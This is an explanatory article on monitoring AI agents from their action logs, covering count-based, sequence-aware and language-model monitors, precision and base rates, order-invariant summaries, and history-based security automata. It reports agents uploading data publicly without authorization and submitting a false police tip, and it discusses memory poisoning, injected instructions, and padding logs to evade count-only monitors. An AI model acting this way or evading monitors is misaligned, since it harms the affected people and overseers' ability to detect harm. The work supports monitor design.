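# Monitoring AI agents by action counts, action order and language-model review

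## What an agent's action log records and how monitors use it

An AI agent is a computer system, usually based on a language model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. The software around the agent keeps an action log, a time-ordered record of what the agent did. A monitor is a program that judges from this log whether the agent did harm. Many monitors first reduce the log to totals, such as the number of emails sent, which discards the order of the actions. A monitor that only counts can detect an agent that deletes four thousand files, but it can't detect harm that consists of permitted actions in the wrong order. Security researchers faced this problem decades ago with ordinary programs, and it has returned now that companies give agents access to email, files and money.

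### Agents, tool calls and log entries

Definitions of "agent" differ. The one above follows *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, uses working criteria instead of a definition. To qualify, a system had to work with some autonomy, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle more than one narrow function. In practice, the complex-goals criterion required a system to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.

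A tool call is a request from the model to run an outside program, such as one that searches the web or opens a file. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, the request holds the tool's name ("get_weather") and its arguments, the details the tool needs ("New York"). The response holds the content (72°F, partly cloudy) and a flag for errors. The agent's software passes the response back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run is one complete pass through a task. Runs vary from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

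Each action leaves one entry in the log. A full entry holds the time, the event type (the label under which the action counts), the arguments and the result. Take an office agent with the task of refunding a customer who paid an invoice twice:

| Line | Time | Event type | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | read customer file | customer 4471 | name, email address, bank details |
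| 2 | 09:14:20 | look up invoice | invoice 882 | €340, paid twice |
| 3 | 09:14:51 | send outside email | to the customer: "We have found the duplicate payment" | sent |
| 4 | 09:15:10 | request approval | refund of €340 to customer 4471 | approved by finance manager |
| 5 | 09:26:33 | make payment | €340 to customer 4471 | paid |
| 6 | 09:26:58 | send outside email | to the customer: "Your refund is on its way" | sent |

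The run is harmless because the agent waited eleven minutes for a person to approve the refund before paying it. If it had paid first and asked for approval afterwards, the log would contain the same six actions with two of them swapped.

Real logs often record less than this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the tool's name but make the arguments and the result opt-in, because both may contain sensitive information. A company that keeps the defaults may end up with little more than event types and times. A monitor can still count the actions in such a log and check their order, but a language model has almost nothing to read. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems usually keep inputs, outputs and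 running costs, while fewer keep the model's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. If the office agent had standing permission to refund anything under €500, a payment without line 4 would be proper, but the log might not show why.

The log matters because an agent's finished work can look fine even when the agent did something wrong to produce it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent had already retrieved the correct data, then uploaded it to a public website without authorization just so that its browser tool would have a web address to cite. Someone who checked only the agent's answer would have had no reason to object.

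### What each kind of monitor receives

A count-based monitor, also called a bag-of-actions monitor, receives only totals and other quantities that stay the same when the log's entries are reordered. The simplest is the count vector, which lists how many times each event type occurs. For the office agent, it is one customer file, one invoice, two outside emails, one approval request and one payment. Event types can be finer than tool names. Bühler and colleagues count how often a run used each command, file and internet host (one run of a citation-checking task made 145 connections to Crossref, a database of scholarly references). They then compare runs by the proportions of these counts. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of one task were more alike than a set that included runs of another task. Counts evidently carry much information about what an agent was doing. But the test was easy,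 because the researchers chose the other task for having the least similar instructions. It also did not measure whether counts can distinguish harmful work from honest work.

A sequence-aware monitor receives the log entries in order, and rearranging them can change its verdict. It may be a hand-written rule, such as "no payment before an approval", or a model that has learned from past runs which events tend to follow others. Many such monitors use only the event types and drop the arguments, which reduces the office agent's log to a list of six labels.

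A language-model monitor receives the log as text, usually with the task and sometimes with the agent's written reasoning, and gives a verdict or a suspicion score. The prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) is typical. It includes the whole run, with the tool calls, tells the monitor to review the user's instructions carefully, and asks whether the agent made justifiable decisions when it had to use judgement. The monitor must also quote at least ten passages from the run as evidence. A monitor that reads the text can notice that an email contains a customer's bank details, which no list of labels would reveal, but it has to read much more. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

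Any of these monitors can work during a run or after it. A live monitor judges each action as it arrives and may be able to stop it. For example, the system in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which uses the model's internal activity instead of a log, allows a tool call, sends it for review or blocks it before it runs. An after-the-run monitor judges the finished log. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works this way, reviewing each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, IT Brief UK reported, though greater speed could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

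A monitor's timing limits what it can determine. Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions from obligations. A monitor can detect a forbidden action, such as reading a private key, as soon as it happens, but it can confirm a missed obligation only after the run ends. A live monitor could hold the office agent's payment at line 5 until someone reviews it, but could not yet determine whether the agent would tell the customer. A monitor that runs afterward can use line 6 to determine that, but only after the €340 has been paid.

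### The precedent of intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or a network for signs of break-in or misuse. On a single machine, it often uses system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or reach the network. The operating system can record each call.

The field goes back to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, which Axelsson quotes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Anderson wanted to catch the "masquerader", a person using someone else's account, and listed four signs: use outside normal hours, abnormal frequency of use, abnormal volume of data, and abnormal patterns of reference to programs or data. Frequency and volume are totals, while patterns of reference may also involve the order of actions.

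Detectors since then have followed two strategies. Some look for known attacks or, more broadly, for violations of a preset policy, and they miss anything not described in advance. Others, called anomaly detectors, build a profile of normal behaviour and flag departures from it. They can catch new attacks, but they also flag new but harmless behaviour. For the office agent, the first strategy would flag a payment made without approval, and the second would flag a run with nine payments when one is usual.

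An agent's action log closely resembles a system-call log. Both list the requests a process makes to the world outside it, each with a label and a time, and a monitor can reduce either log to counts or read it as a sequence. Older experiments on system-call logs are therefore useful for studying agent monitoring, though their results may not apply to agents.

Agent logs have fewer entries than system-call logs, and each entry covers more activity. In one run that Bühler and colleagues recorded at both levels, the agent ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles, and that single logged action produced 35 network connections. They also describe an attack that the agent's log can hide, in which a malicious script uploads the user's private keys and then does the checking the task called for. The agent's log contains one successful tool call, while the system calls include opening the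 key file and connecting to the attacker's server. When the harm is within a single entry like this, it makes no difference whether the monitor counts entries or reads them in order.

Agents' tasks also vary more than those of a mail server, which does much the same work every day and so has a stable profile of normal behaviour. An agent may refund a customer and later draft a contract, and it may even do the same task in different ways. In three successful runs of the citation task, with the same agent and the same model, one run used the download program curl 32 times and the other two never used it. An anomaly detector trained on those two runs could reasonably have flagged the third.

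Finally, the arguments contain free text, whereas the arguments of system calls are mostly file paths, addresses and numbers. Two entries labelled "send outside email" each add one to the same count, though one may be a courtesy note and the other a copy of the customer file.

### How to measure a monitor

For a monitor that either flags a run or lets it pass, the true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful runs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Some studies, including *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, which matters to whoever handles the alarms. F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

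The true positive rate and false positive rate describe how the monitor treats each kind of run. Precision and F1 also depend on how many of the runs are harmful. The table shows results for one monitor, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, on 100,000 runs.

| Share of runs that are harmful | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | F1 |
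|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

Nothing about the monitor changes from row to row. In the first, nearly every alarm is genuine, and in the last, eleven out of twelve are false. If π is the share of harmful runs, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

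When harmful runs are rare, a monitor's precision reaches one half only if its false positive rate is no larger than about the fraction of runs that are harmful times its true positive rate. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the true positive rate is 90%, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.009%.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection. He imagined a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. Catching only 70% of the intrusive records would lower that share to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one per thousand records would lower it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Because false alarms affect the result so much more than missed intrusions, a monitor that reads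 order could be useful for removing false alarms even if it caught no additional harm. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated the staff needed to handle false alarms. With false alarms on 0.37% of network packets, a rate he considered close to the best available, one large network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. A monitor that gives one verdict per run has far fewer chances to be wrong than one that judges every packet or audit record, but harmful runs also seem to be rare. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and no real conversation triggered its highest severity level.

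The same arithmetic helps in interpreting published results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways of finding false successes, runs where the agent reports success but has failed. When each method may flag 10% of runs, a simple classifier based on weighted word frequencies finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are correct. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. The best language-model judge finds 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would find.

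Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate in the last row of the table. "False alarm rate" is ambiguous. Erbacher found papers using it for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are false, and the miss rate. The monitor in the middle row has a false alarm rate of 1% under the first definition and 52% under the second.

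Many monitors give each run a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a run is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful run scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful run scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on how common harm is, so it is useful for comparing monitors across test sets. However, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at low false positive rates. If it scores 5% of harmless runs above every harmful run and ranks the rest correctly, its AUROC is 0.95, but it catches no harmful runs at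 any false positive rate below 5%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends looking at the curve only up to a false positive rate that people could handle in practice.

Small tests cannot establish such low rates. The security rules in AgentSpy caught four of five categories of attack, with no false positives across 50 runs. But a monitor with a true false positive rate of almost 6% would produce no false positives in 50 harmless runs one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless runs with no false positives.

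## What a summary loses when it ignores order

If the office agent pays the €340 refund at 09:15:10 and asks for approval only at 09:26:33, it now breaks the approval rule, but its count vector stays the same. A monitor that receives only this vector must therefore give this run the same verdict as the original run.

### Which summaries are order-invariant

Write a log as a list of entries x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each entry holds an event type and perhaps its arguments and result. A rearrangement π moves the entries to new places in the list. A summary f is order-invariant if, for every π,

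$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = f(x_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, x_{\pi(n)})$$

*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) uses this definition and calls the property permutation invariance. For logs, the definition must also specify that the timestamps stay in place when the entries move. If each entry kept its own timestamp, anyone could sort the entries by time and recover the order.

Much of what companies record about their agents fits this definition. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) lists the usual measures as task success, reward, delay and cost. Total cost and total run time are sums, so they are the same in any order. The set of event types used and the largest single payment are also order-invariant, as is the average of a run's step embeddings (lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of one step). *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes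 this averaging as treating runs as unordered "bags of steps".

More elaborate statistics can have the same property. Arigbabu proposes monitoring action entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of actions that belong to type i. Entropy is low when an agent keeps repeating one action and high when it spreads its actions evenly over many types. In one test, two versions of a study-planning agent each carried out five different steps once, for an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. They would have scored 2.32 bits in any of the 120 possible orders. Arigbabu also proposes trajectory entropy, which measures how much the whole ordered path varies between runs and therefore does depend on order.

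The count vector is the most detailed order-invariant summary of a log's event types. Formal language theory, which treats sequences of symbols as words, calls it the Parikh vector. *Abelian Combinatorics on Words* (Fici and Puzynina, 2022) explains that two words have the same Parikh vector exactly when they are anagrams. An order-invariant summary has the same value for all anagrams, so the count vector determines every such summary of the event types. The largest payment also depends on the events' arguments, so determining it requires a count of complete entries.

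Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved a related result for functions of sets. If the items come from a countable collection, every order-invariant function has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

The function φ turns each item into a vector, and ρ turns the sum of these vectors into the answer. For a log, φ can put a 1 in the position for the entry's event type and 0 everywhere else, so the sum is the count vector. If ρ is a large neural network, it might use the counts better than a simple threshold would, but it could not recover the order.

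### How many logs share one count vector

If a log has n entries and its event types occur c₁, c₂, … times, the number of different orders with that count vector is

$$\frac{n!}{c_1!\, c_2! \cdots}$$

A log of n entries can be arranged in n! ways. Dividing by the factorial of each action type's count removes arrangements that differ only by swapping entries of the same type. The office agent's log has 6!/2! = 360 distinct orders. A ten-step log with counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has 10!/(4! × 3! × 2! × 1!) = 12,600, and a twenty-step log with five steps of each of four types has about 11.7 billion.

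The number of possible count vectors grows far more slowly with log length than the number of possible logs. For logs of n steps with d event types, there are $\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}$ count vectors, a formula that Fici and Puzynina give for words. With four event types, there are 1,048,576 possible ten-step logs but only 286 count vectors.

These figures overstate the practical loss, because most orders never occur. For example, an agent can't write to a customer before looking up the customer's address. The loss matters only if the orders that do occur include both harmful and harmless runs.

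Suppose 1,000 runs have the same action counts and 100 of them are harmful. A count-based monitor with a fixed rule must flag all of them or none. Flagging all of them catches the 100 harmful runs but raises 900 false alarms, while flagging none misses all 100. Flagging half at random would catch about 50 harmful runs and raise about 450 false alarms, so nine in ten alarms would still be false. Flagging all the runs is better than flagging none only if missing a harmful run is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the 100 runs are harmful because payment came before approval, a monitor that checks the order of those two actions could flag exactly those runs.

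Within a group of runs that have the same action counts, a count-based monitor's AUROC is 0.5, because every run gets the same score and ties count as half. Its AUROC over all runs may still be high. If most other such groups contain almost only harmful runs or almost only harmless ones, the monitor loses little by ignoring order.

Ignoring order can even help. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a hospital agent that guides a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent can normally consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. A sequence-aware monitor that had learned only one order could raise a false alarm at the other, while a count-based monitor would treat both alike. A model that ignores order also has less to learn when order is irrelevant. Zaheer and colleagues trained models to add up at most ten digits and then tested them on as many as 100. Their order-invariant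 model remained much more accurate on the longer lists than recurrent networks, which read the digits in sequence.

### Summaries between counts and full order

A monitor can keep part of the order. The table compares the office agent's original run with the run in which it paid first.

| Summary | Approved first and paid first |
|---|---|
| Set of event types used | Same |
| Count vector | Same |
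| Counts per hour | Same |
| Counts per ten minutes | Different: the payment moves from the second window to the first |
| Counts of neighbouring pairs | Different: "approval, payment" becomes "payment, approval" |
| Full order | Different |

A monitor can check more if it keeps the order of actions as well as their counts. *Well Structured Transition Systems with History* (Abdulla, Delzanno and Montali, 2015) adds a log to a mathematical model of a computer system and stores it either as counters or as a word, meaning an ordered sequence of events. Counters are enough to check whether each event has occurred at least a given number of times, but checking whether one event happened at some point after another requires the word.

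**Time windows.** Counting actions separately in each time window can preserve some or all of their order. A single window covering the whole run gives the plain count vector, while windows that each hold at most one event give the full order. The shortest gap between events in the office agent's log is 18 seconds, so 18-second windows would restore the order completely. With longer windows, the result depends partly on where the boundaries fall. The order of two events a few seconds apart is lost if they fall in the same window but kept if a boundary separates them.

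A live monitor can infer order from running totals. If a payment arrives while the number of approvals is still zero, the payment came before any approval. A shallow history automaton, a live monitor that records only which event types have occurred so far, could also catch this payment without storing totals. The limits of order-invariant summaries therefore apply to totals taken at the end of a run, not to every monitor that stores totals.

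An **n-gram** is a run of n consecutive events. Counting single events gives the count vector, and counting long enough n-grams determines the whole order. Pairs are enough for the office agent. Only one order of its six actions matches its pair counts, because every event type except the email occurs once.

Repeated events leave more possibilities open. Take the ten-step log "abacabacbd", where each letter stands for an event type. Its counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so 12,600 orders share its count vector. Karhumäki, Puzynina and colleagues (2016), in *On cardinalities of k-abelian equivalence classes*, derived a formula for how many also share its pair counts. They draw each event type as a point and each neighbouring pair as an arrow from one point to the next. A log is then a route that uses every arrow once, and the number of different logs is

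$$T \prod_x \frac{(c_x - 1)!}{\prod_y c_{xy}!}$$

Here cₓ is the number of times x occurs, and cₓᵧ is the number of times y directly follows x. T is the number of ways to pick one outgoing arrow from every point except the last event's so that the chosen arrows lead from every other point to the last event's point. For this log T is 6, and the formula gives 6 × (3! × 2! × 1! × 0!)/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 9, so adding pair counts reduces the number of possible orders from 12,600 to 9.

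Logs with the same counts of adjacent action pairs can still include both harmful and harmless orders. Let a stand for reading the customer file, b for requesting approval and c for making the payment. In "abaca" the agent requests approval before it pays, and in "acaba" it pays first. Both logs contain the pairs ab, ba, ac and ca once each. The agent reads the file between requesting approval and paying in both logs, so no pair contains both steps.

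Triples distinguish these two logs, since "bac" occurs only in the first and "cab" only in the second. More generally, counts of all n-grams up to length k determine any log of at most 2k − 1 events, according to *Avoidability of long k-abelian repetitions* (2015). This isn't guaranteed for longer logs. If the agent reads the file twice each time, the logs become "aabaacaa" and "aacaabaa", which have the same triple counts. For any n-gram length, enough routine steps around the approval and the payment can make the counts the same whichever came first. Agents often produce such steps when they recheck a file or retry a failed call.

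Longer n-grams also increase the number of possible sequences to count. With 20 event types there are 400 possible pairs and 8,000 possible triples, most of which a monitor may never encounter in its training data. A monitor that adds longer counts still needs the shorter ones. *Separating many words by counting occurrences of factors* (2019) points out that "aba" and "bab" have the same pair counts but different event counts.

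**Pairs at any distance.** A monitor could instead count how often one event occurs anywhere before another. If a is a file read, b an approval and c a payment, "approval before payment" occurs once in "abaca" and never in "acaba", and extra file reads don't change either count. However, this method can't distinguish "approve, pay, pay, approve" from "pay, approve, approve, pay". In both logs, an approval precedes a payment twice and a payment precedes an approval twice, but only the second log begins with an unapproved payment. Counts of neighbouring pairs do distinguish the two, because only the first log has two payments in a row.

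### Event types that carry order

A count also depends on what the monitor treats as one event type. Finer labels, such as the separate files and hosts that Bühler and colleagues count, carry more information. But if each entry's label depends only on that entry, reordering the entries doesn't change the counts.

Counts can reflect order if the labels depend on earlier entries. A monitor could use "email sent after private read" as an event type, or divide payments into "payment after approval" and "payment without earlier approval". The office agent's two runs would then have different count vectors. Labels that included each action's position, such as "payment, fifth step", would put the entire order into the counts. Such a monitor is sequence-aware even though its last stage only counts, because the program that assigns the labels has to read the log in order.

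Counts that include the order of actions may still fail to identify harm. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested a label that marks runs in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending an email. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants malicious content in an agent's stored memory, and the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Among runs with poisoned memory, the label separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.956.

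But honest agents also consult their memory before they write, so harmless runs can have the same order of actions as harmful ones. The label captured this order accurately, and in a test of 13 models it appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs. If one run in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct. Leong concludes that the lookup is a precondition of the attack and doesn't show malice.

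### Where harm can show in a log

Order is one of five places where harm can show.

| Where the harm shows | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | An agent asked only to read a database deletes it | Event types |
| An amount | An agent opens 900 customer files to make one refund | Counts |
| An order | An agent pays a refund and then asks for approval | Event types in order |
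| The arguments | An agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger | The details of the action |
| Several runs | Ten runs each send €490 to one account, just under a €500 approval limit | Combined logs |

A count-based monitor can handle the first two rows if someone has decided which actions are forbidden and which amounts are excessive. A sequence-aware monitor that reads only event types can also handle the third. Neither can detect the harm in the fourth row unless its labels include the relevant details. Any monitor that reads one run at a time can miss the fifth. Leong's memory attacks can also span several runs, when malicious content is saved in one session and used in another.

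An incident from July 2026 shows how much can depend on an action's arguments. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

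A log reduced to event types would show one submitted form, which is unremarkable for an agent that tries out webpages. The order of events would add little, since filling in a form before submitting it is normal. The problem was the website and the text of the tip.

Deliberate attacks, too, can be visible only in a call's arguments. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) examines agents that follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's result. Some of the malicious calls use the same function as a step in the user's own task. The researchers therefore compare arguments as well as functions, and don't label a call malicious if the identical call appears in the attack-free run.

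One case can belong to several rows. If an agent reads a private file and then emails someone outside the company, the order makes a leak possible, but a reviewer may need to read the email to tell whether it contains private information from the file.

### The argument against relying on counts

The case against count-based monitors has three premises:

1. A monitor that receives only order-invariant summaries gives the same verdict to a log and to every rearrangement of it.
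2. Some harmful logs are rearrangements of harmless ones.
3. Harm of this kind is common enough to matter.

If all three are true, count-based monitors either miss a significant amount of harm or catch it only by also flagging the harmless runs with the same counts.

The first premise is true by definition, no matter how sophisticated the monitor is. The only possible dispute is whether a particular monitor fits the definition. For example, it might not if its event types include information about order.

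The second premise needs an argument about what makes an action harmful. The early payment is a plausible example, because an approval is meant to come before the money leaves. It supports the premise most clearly for monitors that count event types. If the monitor counts complete entries, the counts for the two runs may differ, even though the harm still lies in the order. For example, an agent that has already paid might write "please approve the refund I have made", or the finance manager might refuse.

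There are reasons to doubt the third premise, which is a factual claim. An agent that disregards the approval rule may never ask for approval, so the counts would include a payment but no approval. Harmful runs may also contain unusual actions or amounts, so a count-based monitor could catch them without detecting the violation itself. On the other hand, an attacker who knows that a monitor only counts actions could have the agent add a pointless approval request after the payment.

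Only combinations of actions that are harmful in one order and harmless in another support the third premise. If a combination is harmful in every order, a monitor can detect it from a list of the event types used. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work in which individually harmless tool calls formed harmful sequences, with an attack success rate above 90%. This is a strong objection to monitors that judge each call in isolation, but it doesn't by itself establish the third premise.

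Researchers could test this loss directly by counting how many harmful runs have exactly the same action counts as a harmless run. Such matches should be easy to find in short logs with few event types. In long logs, almost every run may have unique counts. Finding no matches would then prove little, because a monitor must also judge combinations of counts it has never encountered. For those logs, researchers have to train monitors with and without access to order and compare their errors on new runs.

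## Which rules of conduct need order to be checked

The rules an agent must follow determine whether some harmful logs contain the same actions as harmless ones in a different order. The office agent's early payment breaks the rule "get approval before paying", but it is allowed under the rule "every payment must have an approval by the end of the day" if the finance manager approves it later that day. If each approval covers one payment, a monitor can check the second rule by comparing the day's total approvals and payments. Researchers in access control, the part of computer security that deals with what a program may do, have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce and how much history it has to store.

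### What a live monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that track a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about later steps, so the rules it enforces must be prefix-closed, meaning that once a run breaks the rule, no later step can undo the violation. "Get approval before paying" is prefix-closed because a later approval doesn't change the fact that the payment was made without one.

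The end-of-day rule is not prefix-closed, because an afternoon approval can make up for an unapproved morning payment. A live monitor must either allow the payment without knowing whether approval will come, or block it and stop some runs that would have complied by the end of the day. Blocking enforces a stricter rule. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one, but may also forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case every run. For the end-of-day rule, a monitor that checks only the final totals does better than any live monitor.

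A violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, which rules out open-ended obligations such as "the agent must eventually write to the customer". That rule becomes enforceable if it sets a deadline, such as one hour.

Schneider describes the enforceable rules with security automata. The automaton's current state represents everything the monitor has stored. Each action either leads to a next state or has no permitted move, in which case the monitor stops the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it permits every action. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", where it permits every action except sending. The definition allows infinitely many states, so a state can hold the whole log so far. Practical monitors store less, and the rules they can enforce depend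 on what they store.

### Monitors that remember only a set

In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) studied shallow history automata, which remember only the set of past events. Fong proved that they are weaker than general security automata by giving a rule they can't enforce. The rule permits two complete runs, abcd and badc, and their beginnings, and forbids everything else.

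The automaton stores the same set, {a, b}, after ab and after ba. It must permit c next, because abcd is a permitted run, and d next, because badc is one too. It therefore permits d after ab, which takes it to the set {a, b, d}. It must permit c from that set, because badc reaches the same set before its last step. So the automaton accepts abdc, which the rule forbids.

A first-come, first-served queue has this structure. Let a and b stand for accepting requests from Alice and Bob, and c and d for answering Alice and Bob. In abcd and badc, the agent answers the requests in the order it accepted them. In abdc, it accepts Alice's request first but answers Bob first. Just before it answers Bob, the set of past events is {a, b}, whoever came first. Counting wouldn't help, because a and b have each occurred once in either case.

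The proof assumes a fixed set of events. Fong notes that if every event carried its position in the run, a shallow history automaton could enforce whatever a general one can. The position labels would preserve the order of events, as they do in a count.

Many useful rules can be checked from the set of past actions, without knowing their order. One is the Chinese Wall policy, which keeps a consultant who has seen one company's data from seeing its competitors' data. Suppose an agent at a consultancy works with files from two rival banks and an oil company. At first it may open any of them. Once it opens a file from one bank, the monitor blocks the other bank's files. The agent may still open more of the first bank's files, and it may open the oil company's files because the oil company doesn't compete with the bank.

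Fong considered enforcing this policy and three others during a run. The table adds whether each policy could also be checked afterwards using only the set left at the end.

| Policy | What it requires | Is the final set enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wall | No access to the data of two competitors | Yes |
| One-out-of-k authorization | All of a program's actions fit one of k profiles, such as "browser" (network, temporary files) or "editor" (user files, temporary files) | Yes |
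| Low-water-mark | A program that has read untrustworthy data doesn't then write to anything more trustworthy | No, because writing first and reading later is acceptable |
| Assured pipeline | Each data object goes through fixed steps in order, such as create, check and release | No, because a log can contain all the steps in the wrong order |

The low-water-mark and assured-pipeline policies support the second premise of the argument against counts, because reordering the actions in a compliant run can violate them. This isn't true of the other two policies. For example, an agent violates the Chinese Wall policy exactly when its log shows that it opened files from two competitors, in any order.

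### How much a monitor must remember

A live monitor can enforce a rule about order without storing the order of actions, as the low-water-mark policy shows. Schneider's example is another such rule. Applied to an agent, it forbids sending outside email after reading the customer file.

| Run | Set just before the email | Live verdict | Set at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, then read | Empty | Allow | {email, read} |
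| Read, then email | {read} | Block | {email, read} |

The set before the email contains only earlier events, so it shows the order. By the end of the run, the two sets are equal. A monitor that runs afterwards can reach the same verdicts as the live rule by replaying the ordered log through it, but not if it receives only the final set.

A live monitor can enforce the rule that each payment needs its own earlier approval by keeping running counts and allowing a payment only if there have been more approvals than payments so far. It allows "approve, pay, approve, pay" and stops "approve, pay, pay, approve" at the second payment, when both counts are one. A set of the actions taken so far isn't enough, because after one approval it contains "approval" for the rest of the run, and any number of payments would pass.

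Both runs end with two approvals and two payments. These four actions have six possible orders, and only two of them follow the rule (the other is "approve, approve, pay, pay"). With n approvals and n payments, one order in n + 1 follows the rule. With nine of each, nine tenths of the possible orders contain an unapproved payment even though the totals balance. Agents don't choose orders at random, so this isn't an estimate of how often violations occur. The final totals reveal one kind of violation, a run with more payments than approvals.

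Running totals also depend on when an action starts to count. InfoQ (2026) reported an example from Amazon Web Services, which offers Dogwood, a rule language for agents. An agent with a $5,000 cap requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, all three go through, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. A rule that adds up requests stops the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

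Live counts also can't enforce another common rule, which forbids deploying software if the code has changed since its last review. The rule allows the run "edit, review, deploy", because the reviewer has seen the code that goes live. It forbids "review, edit, deploy", because the agent changed the code after the review. Just before deployment, both runs contain one edit and one review, so a monitor that stores only counts must allow both deployments or block both. Storing one bit that records whether the code has changed since its last review is enough to tell them apart.

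Storing whether the code has changed since its last review is enough. Every edit sets this value to yes, and every review sets it to no.

| Step | First run | Changed since review? | Second run | Changed since review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit | Yes | Review | No |
| 2 | Review | No | Edit | Yes |
| 3 | Deploy: allow | No | Deploy: block | Yes |

Counts work for payments because each payment uses up exactly one approval, so the monitor can subtract payments from approvals. But a review clears all earlier edits, however many there were. Similarly, a logout ends an earlier login, and a customer can withdraw consent. Sets and counts of actions only grow, while checking these rules requires a memory that some events can reset.

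Fong added such resets to shallow history automata by letting an event delete others from the set. If a review deletes "edit", the monitor can block any deployment while "edit" is in the set. Resets also let the monitor handle pipelines in which work loops back to an earlier step.

The automaton still can't enforce some rules. Fong constructed an artificial example with two event types, a and b. The rule limits how many a's may follow the first three events, and the limit is different for each of the eight possible sequences of those events. But two event types form only four sets, so at least two of the sequences leave the same set in memory, and the automaton can't apply a separate limit to each. For an office agent, the practical difficulty is more likely to be the number of bits. A review of one file shouldn't clear the edits to another, so each file needs its own bits.

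### Languages for rules about order

Writing an automaton for each rule by hand is laborious, so researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks agents' runs with the most common version, whose operators are "next", "eventually", "globally" (at every step) and "until". These operators describe the run from a given point onward. A live monitor has a record only of past steps, which can be described with matching operators such as "previously" and "since".

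Bauer, Goré and Tiu (2009), in *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring*, built a rule language on these past operators. With S for "since" and ¬ for "not", the deployment rule is

$$\text{deploy} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{edit}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{review})$$

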